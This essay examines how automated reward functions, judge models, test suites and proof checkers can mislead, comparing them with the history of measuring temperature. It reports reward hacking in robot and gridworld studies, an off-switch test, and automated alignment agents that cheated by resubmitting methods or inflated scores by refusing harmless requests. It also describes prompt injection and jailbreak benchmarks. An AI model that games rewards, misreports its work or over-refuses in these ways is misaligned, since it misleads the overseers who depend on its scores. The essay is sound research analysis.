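Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. For walking, the reference reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed and low effort. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable reward. Because these two were not trained, they show that the reward itself permits such behaviour, whereas the learned gaits alone might have reflected a quirk of training.

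Designers don't always need natural movement, and an ugly gait might be acceptable in a warehouse robot. One Assistax result is much harder to defend. A policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently didn't outweigh the rest. The policy also scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences, so including that reward in the selection could have exposed the problem.

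The judge model also had trouble with high-scoring policies. Its ratings of low-scoring policies matched people's, but its ratings of high-scoring ones differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. The researchers conclude that the judge is least reliable on the policies that matter most in a search. That may be right, but the comparison assumes that the benchmark score is correct. On HumanoidBench the high scores are the misleading ones, so where the judge's rating differed from the score, the rating may sometimes have been right.

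The human study is small, and the researchers call it preliminary. Its only two raters were both authors who knew the study's purpose. Other raters might well produce different correlations, though probably few would describe a backwards hop as walking. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings. Because the researchers chose clips to cover a wide range of scores, this percentage does not estimate how often searches go wrong.

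### Rewards that fail in training

In the HumanoidBench cases, the measure of success was at fault, but model-written reward functions can also fail by a measure that everyone accepts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in grid worlds where, for example, a system has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One model-written reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point. The system learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. The researchers call this reward flooding. Other rewards failed because the model had misread the interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

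On the harder version of the key task, systems succeeded 2.3% of the time without any added reward and 58.3% of the time with a reward the model wrote in one attempt. In a second method, a program ran short training trials and reported likely faults to the model, such as high reward with little success. The model then revised its code, and the success rate rose to 97.6%.

Much of this gain seems to have come from telling the model beforehand how rewards tend to fail, rather than from the diagnosis. Success was still 87.6% when the model received the trial results and a standing list of common failures, but no specific warnings. The researchers also compared one-attempt and revised rewards written with the same advance guidance. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warnings could also mislead the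 model. In a small test on another task, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the warning about reward hacking.

A search with a sound F would reject a flooded reward, since walking in circles doesn't reach the goal. But even a sound F can mislead when a program applies it too early. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the results. On a cabinet-opening task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward with plenty of partial credit, while later ones favoured another reward. Starting with the partial-credit reward, then switching to one closer to the task, gave a peak success of 0.389, compared with 0.215 when the closer reward was used throughout.

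Both averages later fell, to 0.163 and 0.022. A search that scores each run by its best saved policy, as *Eureka* does, would keep a policy from near the peak. That is reasonable if the policy is as good as its score, but some of the peak may be due to luck.

Models also write tests used as rewards in programming tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), models wrote new tests for tasks whose existing tests accepted wrong solutions. Of these new tests, 61.9% rejected a solution known to be correct, so training on them would have penalised good work. The researchers could detect this because every task came with a correct solution. Wang and colleagues' program similarly relied on information about whether the system had reached the goal.

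### A visible reward and a hidden score

Some test environments contain two coded measures, so researchers can compare them exactly. The AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017, include several small worlds with a reward that the learning system receives and a hidden performance score that reflects what the designers wanted.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these worlds into text for language models. In Boat Race, the model earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress round the track. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty, but the visible reward omits the penalty when the supervisor is away. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every plant look watered. In Safe Interruptibility, the route has an off-switch that the model should not avoid or disable.

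| World | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, whereas the Qwen model completed laps. The prompts described no goal, so it seems harsh to call every low hidden score reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another Qwen model to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so the missing instruction explained part of the failure, but it still did much worse than the first Qwen model, which had worked out the task without being told.

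Their training experiments are stronger evidence about optimisation. Before training, smaller Qwen models did badly on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two scores. After training on the visible reward in Boat Race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 22 on that reward, but their hidden scores ended near 0. They had found the back-and-forth trick early, and training reinforced it before they tried a lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve a similar problem in Absent Supervisor, where the model explored more at first and then settled on the same shortcut.

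A hidden score can represent the parts of the designers' intention that they could write down but left out of the reward. In a world with a few dozen squares, those parts may be nearly everything the designers care about. Researchers can then measure how far training on the reward moves behaviour away from those parts, which they can't do for a gait that nobody has fully described.

But a hidden score can't capture everything the designers intended. In the off-switch test, the Qwen model scored 41.27. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect and walked straight into it, so the score isn't evidence that it was willing to be shut down. After the shutdown, the model concluded that it must have picked the object up. The score was correct in that the model didn't avoid the switch, but the designers presumably hoped for a model that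 would also leave alone a switch it recognised.

The score is also hidden only from the system in training. If developers train 80 models and keep the one with the highest hidden score, that score has become F, and the winner's curse applies to it. The two measures might agree on every ordinary policy, as Bridgman's pressure scales agreed at low pressures, but disagree on the one the developers select. To check that policy, the developers would need evidence they had not used to choose it.

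## Results that can be checked by machine

Some evidence involves no judgment about quality. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive the proof looks or how many attempts failed first. This kind of check is the strongest candidate for a standard for judging AI work that is independent of the people and models that produced it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians read them for mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean instead needs the theorem and the proof in a formal language, where every symbol has an exact definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, which shows whether the author assumed the difficult part as an axiom.

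This makes a long search much safer. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each submit a wrong proof. A judge model that mistakenly accepts one wrong proof in 1,000 will accept about ten of them, whereas a sound kernel will accept none, so the winner's curse does not arise. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study closely, and other people can write separate checkers for the same proof.

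The guarantee covers only the formal statement, however. Take the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A model might formalise it like this:

For every N, there are two different primes p and q, both above N, with q − p ≤ 2.

That looks right because two odd primes can't differ by 1, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 11 − 17 = 0. Any two primes meet the condition as long as p is the larger one, and the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about twin primes. A search would probably find this proof first, because it is much easier than the intended one.

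In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh tested how often models could translate competition problems from English into Lean and then prove them. The problems came from miniF2F, a standard collection, and the models got credit only if the formal version matched the English one. The best combination of models succeeded on about 36% of the problems. Published success rates were 97% for formalising problems and 69% for proving them, which would give about 67% if the two were independent. The 36% doesn't separate bad formalisations from failed proofs, but the researchers traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the English and formal versions. They also found that miniF2F, which had been in use for years, contained such mismatches in more than half of its own problems.

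### Two proofs about fluids

Even when a formal statement matches its English version exactly, people may disagree about whether it was the right question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid such as water, with velocity u and pressure p:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, and ∇ · u = 0

In the first equation, the fluid's acceleration comes from internal friction (ν is the viscosity), differences in pressure, and an outside force f. The second makes the fluid incompressible. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

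The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, poses the problem in four versions. Two assert that smooth flows stay smooth forever when the external force f is zero, one for a fluid that fills all of space and one for a flow that repeats periodically in space. The other two assert that a flow can break down, and they allow any smooth f that meets certain conditions. The four versions could all be true if fluids always stayed smooth without an external force but could break down under the right one.

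In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof by an internal AI system. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof establishes the two breakdown versions of the problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches, and spins faster as its core shrinks. OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), said that the search took 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 on the Lean version. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that blowup can happen with no outside force, and their proof also has a Lean version.

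Lean accepts both proofs, and both are correct. The September proof meets the Clay Institute's 2000 wording, but it uses an external force, so it doesn't show whether a fluid left to itself can blow up. The November proof answers that question. Someone could reasonably say that the force makes the September result less interesting, or that insisting on f = 0 changes the question after it has been answered. Further checking in Lean would not settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what people wanted to know.

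Mathematicians also wanted more than a correct yes or no. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that the answer would not transform weather forecasting or climate models, because the practical strengths and limits of fluid simulation are already well understood. Much of the problem's value lay in the advances that work on it might bring, and Tao worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could ruin the problem as a source of such advances.

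Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the November results by how well people understand them. The strategy of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof is broadly clear, though the written version still needs work. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically, then shows rigorously that an exact one lies nearby. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, exists only as an enormous Lean file. Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but they are still trying to extract the proof's strategy and learn why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison is limited because the rules of Go determine what counts as winning, but nothing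 similar determines which theorems are worth having or what a proof should teach.

### Programs and their tests

Software can be checked automatically with tests, each of which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Running a test is as mechanical as checking a proof, but a test covers only one case, while a proof can cover infinitely many. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. If the tests use only numbers below 57, a program would also pass if it computed Kripke's "quus", which matches addition for those numbers but otherwise returns 5.

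Developers can instead prove that a program meets a specification for every possible input, but the formal specification may again fail to capture what they intended. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This requirement is easy to forget because people who sort things by hand take it for granted.

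Some of what developers want is hard to express as a test or a specification. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, yet none of the code that METR reviewed was ready for the projects to adopt. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that would be hard to maintain. Current models are far more capable, so the 38% is out of date. But the reason for the gap still applies. The tests checked what the code did, and the maintainers also cared how easy it would be to work with later.

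Physical measurements can show that a result is wrong using information that no program contains. If a humanoid's gait exploits an error in the simulated floor, walking a few metres on a real floor will reveal it. A force sensor in a test dummy would detect a robot arm pressing as hard as the itch-scratching arm did in simulation, however high its reward. The sensor needs calibration, as Bridgman's gauges did, and it measures only force, so someone still has to decide how much force is acceptable on a patient's arm.

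### Automated alignment researchers

Safety researchers have tried to develop checks for their own field that a program can run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. (This is Chen Yueh-Han, not the Chen of the study on edited scientific claims.) The study covers ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is processing.

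For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It writes a short paper describing a new training method, along with the code.
3. A monitor, which is also a language model, rejects code that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
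4. The code trains the target model for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five published benchmarks and posts the result.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4, and the score is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore can't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

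The best methods substantially reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

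Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison between agents and human researchers. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The study is better evidence that agents can search quickly once someone has supplied good measures.

People supplied those measures. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures and the benchmarks, nearly all of which other researchers had designed. Before including a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the responses showed the intended failure, not just confusion about the task. This check is sensible, but it can miss many errors. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, there is a 28% chance that a random sample of 25 will contain no wrong labels.

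Many of the scores also come from judge models rather than fixed rules. So do the scores from Petri, an auditing tool that the researchers used as a further test. In Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario, talks to the trained model, and grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. This check is automatic, but its grades can be wrong in the same ways as any judge model's.

### How the choice of benchmark changed the result

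Chen and colleagues tested how much the results depended on using several benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods produced almost no average improvement on the others.

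Refusing more requests was an easy way to improve the jailbreak score. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed it. Some of the rejected models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests. People had anticipated this problem and added the check, which kept the agents from returning such models.

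A method did not pass the checks if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The reported methods lowered the model's score on following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They all still passed, because the test had only 200 questions and drops of this size were within its margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that the model kept its abilities.

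Higher benchmark scores also brought smaller returns near the top of the leaderboard. For two failures, the researchers audited four methods each with Petri, where a lower grade is safer:

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
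| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception had a positive benchmark score, but the model it produced behaved worse in the audit than the untrained model. Audit behavior improved a great deal from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, but hardly at all from the middle to the top. The benchmarks may capture only part of honesty, and the agents may already have made all the gains possible on that part. Or small models may be unable to improve further. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

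Some agents tried to get a high score without a better method. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which fairly describes the winner's curse. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

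### Tasks without an automatic check

An agent needs a benchmark to improve against, and no benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusions to problems that have benchmarks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think a similar restriction applies to AI progress in general. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

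There is good reason to expect such a gap, because a proof checker or a set of tests can grade millions of attempts at almost no cost, which makes it well suited to providing rewards for reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Automatic checking therefore makes models better at tasks with checkable answers and makes the improvement easy to demonstrate.

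METR's evidence also points to a gap between coding and tasks that need judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and its latest tests add longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits their weak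 results at choosing between safety proposals in *TASTE*.

Kapoor and colleagues think the gap is growing, which is harder to establish. Task length in human hours and the opinions of METR's staff are not on a common scale, and reviewers may have become more demanding. The evidence that models are behind on open-ended work seems strong if one trusts the reviewers, but no proof checker can assess this work in their place.

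Safety research needs open-ended judgment even when each experiment has a clear result, because someone has to decide what the results show together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating this research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work. For example, a hundred agents could each report a correct benchmark score, but the conclusion that the model is honest could still be false if all the benchmarks left out the same situation.

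A machine check can independently establish that a result meets a given specification, but not that the specification captures what people want. The check is most useful when people can examine the specification far more easily than the results. A mathematician can read the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in a few lines, compare it with what others have meant by it for more than a century, and then rely on Lean to check an enormous proof. The formal definitions behind those lines need the same care, but many other theorems use them too, so mistakes in them have a good chance of being found. Honesty has no such short definition for people to examine. The agents that worked on deception instead had a few hundred test questions, of which people had read about 25 per benchmark.

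## Revising a goal and its measure together

Someone who doubts that 25 examples are enough to check a benchmark can ask for a better check, and then ask what makes that one good. The ancient Greek sceptics thought such questioning could never reach a satisfactory answer. Sextus Empiricus, a physician who recorded their arguments around AD 200, left three options for anyone defending a standard. They can appeal to another standard, which needs its own defence, and so on forever. They can appeal to the standard itself, which is circular. Or they can assume it without a defence, but then an opponent can equally assume a different one.

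The justification for a measure can rest on an assumption, be circular, or depend on something else that needs justifying, and reward design has examples of all three. *Eureka* takes the fitness function F, which scores the trained policies, as given. A model that grades behaviour by criteria it wrote relies on its own standard. Researchers who calibrate a judge on human labels then have to defend the labels.

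The sceptics' argument is hard to fault, but it applies equally to temperature, which laboratories now measure to within a thousandth of a degree.

### Temperature before thermometers

People can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something they can see, such as the length of a column of mercury. To get the temperature X from the length Y, they need the law that connects the two, X = f(Y). To test a proposed f, they must compare its results with known values of X, which requires a thermometer they already trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. It is also known as the coordination problem. *Statistics is not measurement* describes it as a general difficulty in the early stages of a science, whenever researchers have to infer a quantity they can't observe.

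The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different fluids gave different temperatures. Makers marked the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal parts, which assumes that the fluid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read about 44, and one filled with water about 26. They agreed at 0 and 100 only because their makers had marked them that way.

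Water is easy to rule out as a thermometer fluid because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees and then expands. A water thermometer therefore reads about the same at 8 degrees as at freezing, although anyone can feel the difference by hand. No one can tell by touch whether mercury or alcohol expands more evenly, and the physicist Ernst Mach thought that no other test could settle it either. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that, for Mach, "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until scientists choose a standard fluid. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach took the same view of the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved, since an undetectable force might stretch everything alike. Both ended the regress with a convention, much as Bridgman did with operational definitions.

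Tal objects that this makes the choice sound more arbitrary than it was. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without needing to know the true temperature. A bath of oil has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer gives true readings, any two instruments of that type must agree in the same bath. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, which also expands with heat, and found that their readings differed by several degrees at about 350 degrees. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much more closely. Evidence of this kind led physicists to base the temperature scale on the expansion of air.

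The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't show that one is accurate. Sealed tubes with "20" painted on them would agree perfectly even though they measure nothing. Agreement among air thermometers likewise did not prove that air expands evenly, and Regnault did not claim it did.

### Standards that correct their sources

*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes the cruder instruments that preceded Regnault's thermometers. People noticed that fluids swelled when things felt hotter, so they built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is warmer than another but give no number. They trusted thermoscopes at first because the readings roughly matched sensation, but later trusted them over sensation. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows that it is colder.

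Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt a standard they suspect is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* mention his comparison with a pair of scratched glasses, which still let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

The notes also give a small example of why a poor starting point need not matter. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he wanted to find. Chang's solution is to start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, and repeat, each time starting the vessel at the temperature just measured.

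Suppose that without the vessel the liquids would reach 40 degrees, and that the vessel contributes a fifth of the result:

reading = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × starting temperature of the vessel

If the vessel starts at 50, the successive readings are 42, 40.4 and 40.08. Each round keeps only a fifth of the previous error, because the rest of the reading comes from the liquids. If the whole reading came from the vessel, each reading would repeat the last guess and the error would never shrink.

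Now suppose the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high. The readings settle just as smoothly, but at 42. Iteration removes the error in the first guess but not an error that every round repeats.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that nobody could have settled what temperature is without knowing what counts as measuring it, or vice versa, but that scientists could refine their answers to both questions together. Each step made theory and instruments fit each other better. In his view, this process seems unjustified only to someone who insists on a starting point that presupposes nothing.

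A determined sceptic could still ask why a better fit should count in favour of a standard. I doubt van Fraassen has an answer that would satisfy Sextus, but people don't need one to choose between two thermometers.

### Agreement between unlike methods

Chang accepts that nobody can compare a reading with the truth directly, and therefore thinks scientists should judge progress by qualities such as consistency, precision and scope rather than by closeness to the truth.

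Isaac thinks they can claim more. In the early twentieth century, physicists estimated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, in very different ways. Jean Perrin used the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan used the charge on oil drops and treated the same jittering as a source of error. Others used the blue of the sky. All these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement was not independent evidence for that. But none of them assumed a value for the constant, and they gave nearly the same one.

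Isaac also argues that numbers are harder to adjust than categories. Astronomers could change the definition of a planet to decide whether Pluto counted as one. But if thermometers in two vessels of boiling water are a degree apart, redefining "boiling" won't remove the difference, and someone has to find out how the vessels differ. Isaac concludes that when measurements by different methods become more precise and closer together, the methods are measuring something fixed in the world, even if the theory of what it is later changes.

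It is hard to believe that the methods of measuring Avogadro's constant share a bias, as all the readings did in the example with the faulty thermometer, because the bias would need to have about the same effect on measurements of oil drops as on measurements of the colour of the sky.

Shared drift is more plausible among similar instruments. The official world time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and a clock gets more weight the better it has matched the average in the past. A large group of clocks that drifted together could therefore keep its high weights. Isaac points out that the average also depends on comparisons with caesium clocks, which tie it to the behaviour of atoms. If researchers weighted a panel of judge models by agreement, they would need a similar outside reference.

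### Criteria that change during grading

Developers who want to grade a language model's output face a similar circular problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the developer edits them and marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine developers tried it on a model meant to pick out named entities, such as companies and people, in 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

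Some changes look like discoveries. Participants saw new kinds of bad output and wanted to add criteria for them. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a whole hashtag ("#Nike") and sometimes only the name ("Nike"), and began to rethink the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

Other changes look more like concessions. Two participants first required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most entities. Perhaps the original rule was too strict, or perhaps the participants lowered their standard to suit the model. Their marks alone can't show which. Isaac's argument about numbers doesn't rule out a lowered standard, because the participants were free to change what counted as good or bad.

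A study of nine people and one task can show that criteria drift, but not how often. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested for drift with tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after reading an output. The criteria drifted here too, and the three groups' criteria became more alike because in the second phase they all wrote about features of the output they had just read.

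This convergence is much weaker evidence than the agreement on Avogadro's constant, because everyone had just read the same text. Szymanski and colleagues warn that models' criteria may overfit to flawed answers. The experts wrote criteria in response to errors in the output and the lay users in response to gaps, but the models responded to neither.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether judge models can improve a rubric through their disagreements alone. Their method resembles Regnault's test. Five judge models scored the same items, a program found the clauses of the rubric on which they disagreed most, and another model rewrote those clauses without access to any human ratings. For comparison, the researchers also had the model rewrite an equal number of other clauses. These are the results for a set of news summaries that experts had rated, where 1 would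 mean perfect agreement in either column:

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | **0.646** | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | **0.516** |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but did not detectably change their agreement with the experts, since the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Han and Kim's explanation is that a model can make an ambiguous clause definite without knowing which meaning the experts had in mind. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the model that rewrote the clauses, so they may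 have shared an interpretation from the start.

Revising a criterion also does nothing if the judge ignores the revision. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model reverse the meaning of the criteria for grading Gemma's and LLaMA's answers in health conversations. The verdicts should have reversed too, but they did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A few of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, but the researchers checked their quality by hand, so such errors probably can't explain these low figures.

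### Separate methods, and control over errors

Several conditions determine whether automated objectives can improve as thermometers did, and the most important is a separate method of measurement. Franklin and colleagues argued in 1989 that a physicist can use a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, even though the thermometer relies on that law. The test avoids circularity, they argued, if the physicist first checks the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on pressure instead.

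Something similar is often possible with robots, because a force sensor doesn't rely on the camera and a test on a real floor isn't affected by the simulator's errors. In the BIRD study, comparing the human ratings with the benchmark score revealed some faults in both.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) discusses a system with no separate way to measure what it predicts. Predictive policing software is meant to forecast crime, but it learns from arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but for historical reasons one gets 60% of the patrols. If arrests rise in proportion to patrols, that district will produce 60% of the arrests, and software that assigns patrols by arrests will send it 60% of them again. The patrols affect the measurement as the vessel did in Fahrenheit's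 problem, but here they account for the entire difference between the districts. A survey asking residents about crimes they had suffered would have its own errors, but those would depend much less on the patrols.

A separate method can help even before anyone knows which method is right. *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement* (Ohnesorge, 2023) gives the example of the Earth's shape. In the 1670s Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock from Paris lost two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. Gravity was evidently weaker there, which suggested the Earth was not a perfect sphere. Newton calculated that it was flattened at the poles by one part in 230. Christiaan Huygens, who rejected Newton's idea that all particles of matter attract each other, calculated one part in 578, and clocks on a voyage from the Cape of Good Hope seemed to support him.

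The astronomers Giovanni Domenico Cassini and his son Jacques trusted neither theory. They surveyed the length of a degree of latitude in different parts of France, which requires geometry but no theory of gravity. Their northern degree came out 97 toises shorter than the southern one, or about 190 metres in 111 kilometres, so they concluded that the Earth was elongated at the poles. Expeditions to Lapland and Peru in the 1730s and 1740s showed that it is in fact flattened, by about one part in 298 according to modern measurements. The Cassinis' method made the fewest theoretical assumptions but gave the worst answer, because a tiny surveying error was enough to reverse the result.

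Although these people had no shared theory of the Earth's shape, each felt obliged to explain the others' measurements. Newton attributed some of the discrepancies to heat, which lengthens a pendulum. Scientists could test this effect by warming a pendulum and measuring how much longer it became, even though they could not change the shape of the Earth. In *Pluralizing measurement* (2022), Ohnesorge argues that how severe a coordination problem is depends on how well scientists can predict and control such disturbances, and that they gain this control gradually by adding methods that rely on different physical signs.

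By this standard, reward designers are in a good position. They can run one policy twice in a simulator and change only the camera angle, the friction of the floor or the size of the time steps. This lets them find out what affects a score far more easily than Newton could with his pendulums, though they still have to decide which factors the score should depend on.

### Time, adaptation and the power to refuse

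Errors also have to show up while people can still act on them. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, people can see it within minutes. A simulated robot's fall shows up just as quickly, but damage to its joints may take months to appear, and the value of a safety research proposal may take years to become clear. If an error appears only after the search has ended, the designers can correct the next search, but the first system may already have done something irreversible.

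Temperature was also convenient because the choice of thermometer does not change how hot the oil is. Policies, however, change in response to the measure. When a person corrected the gait of *Eureka*'s humanoid, for example, each of the first two corrections led to a new fault.

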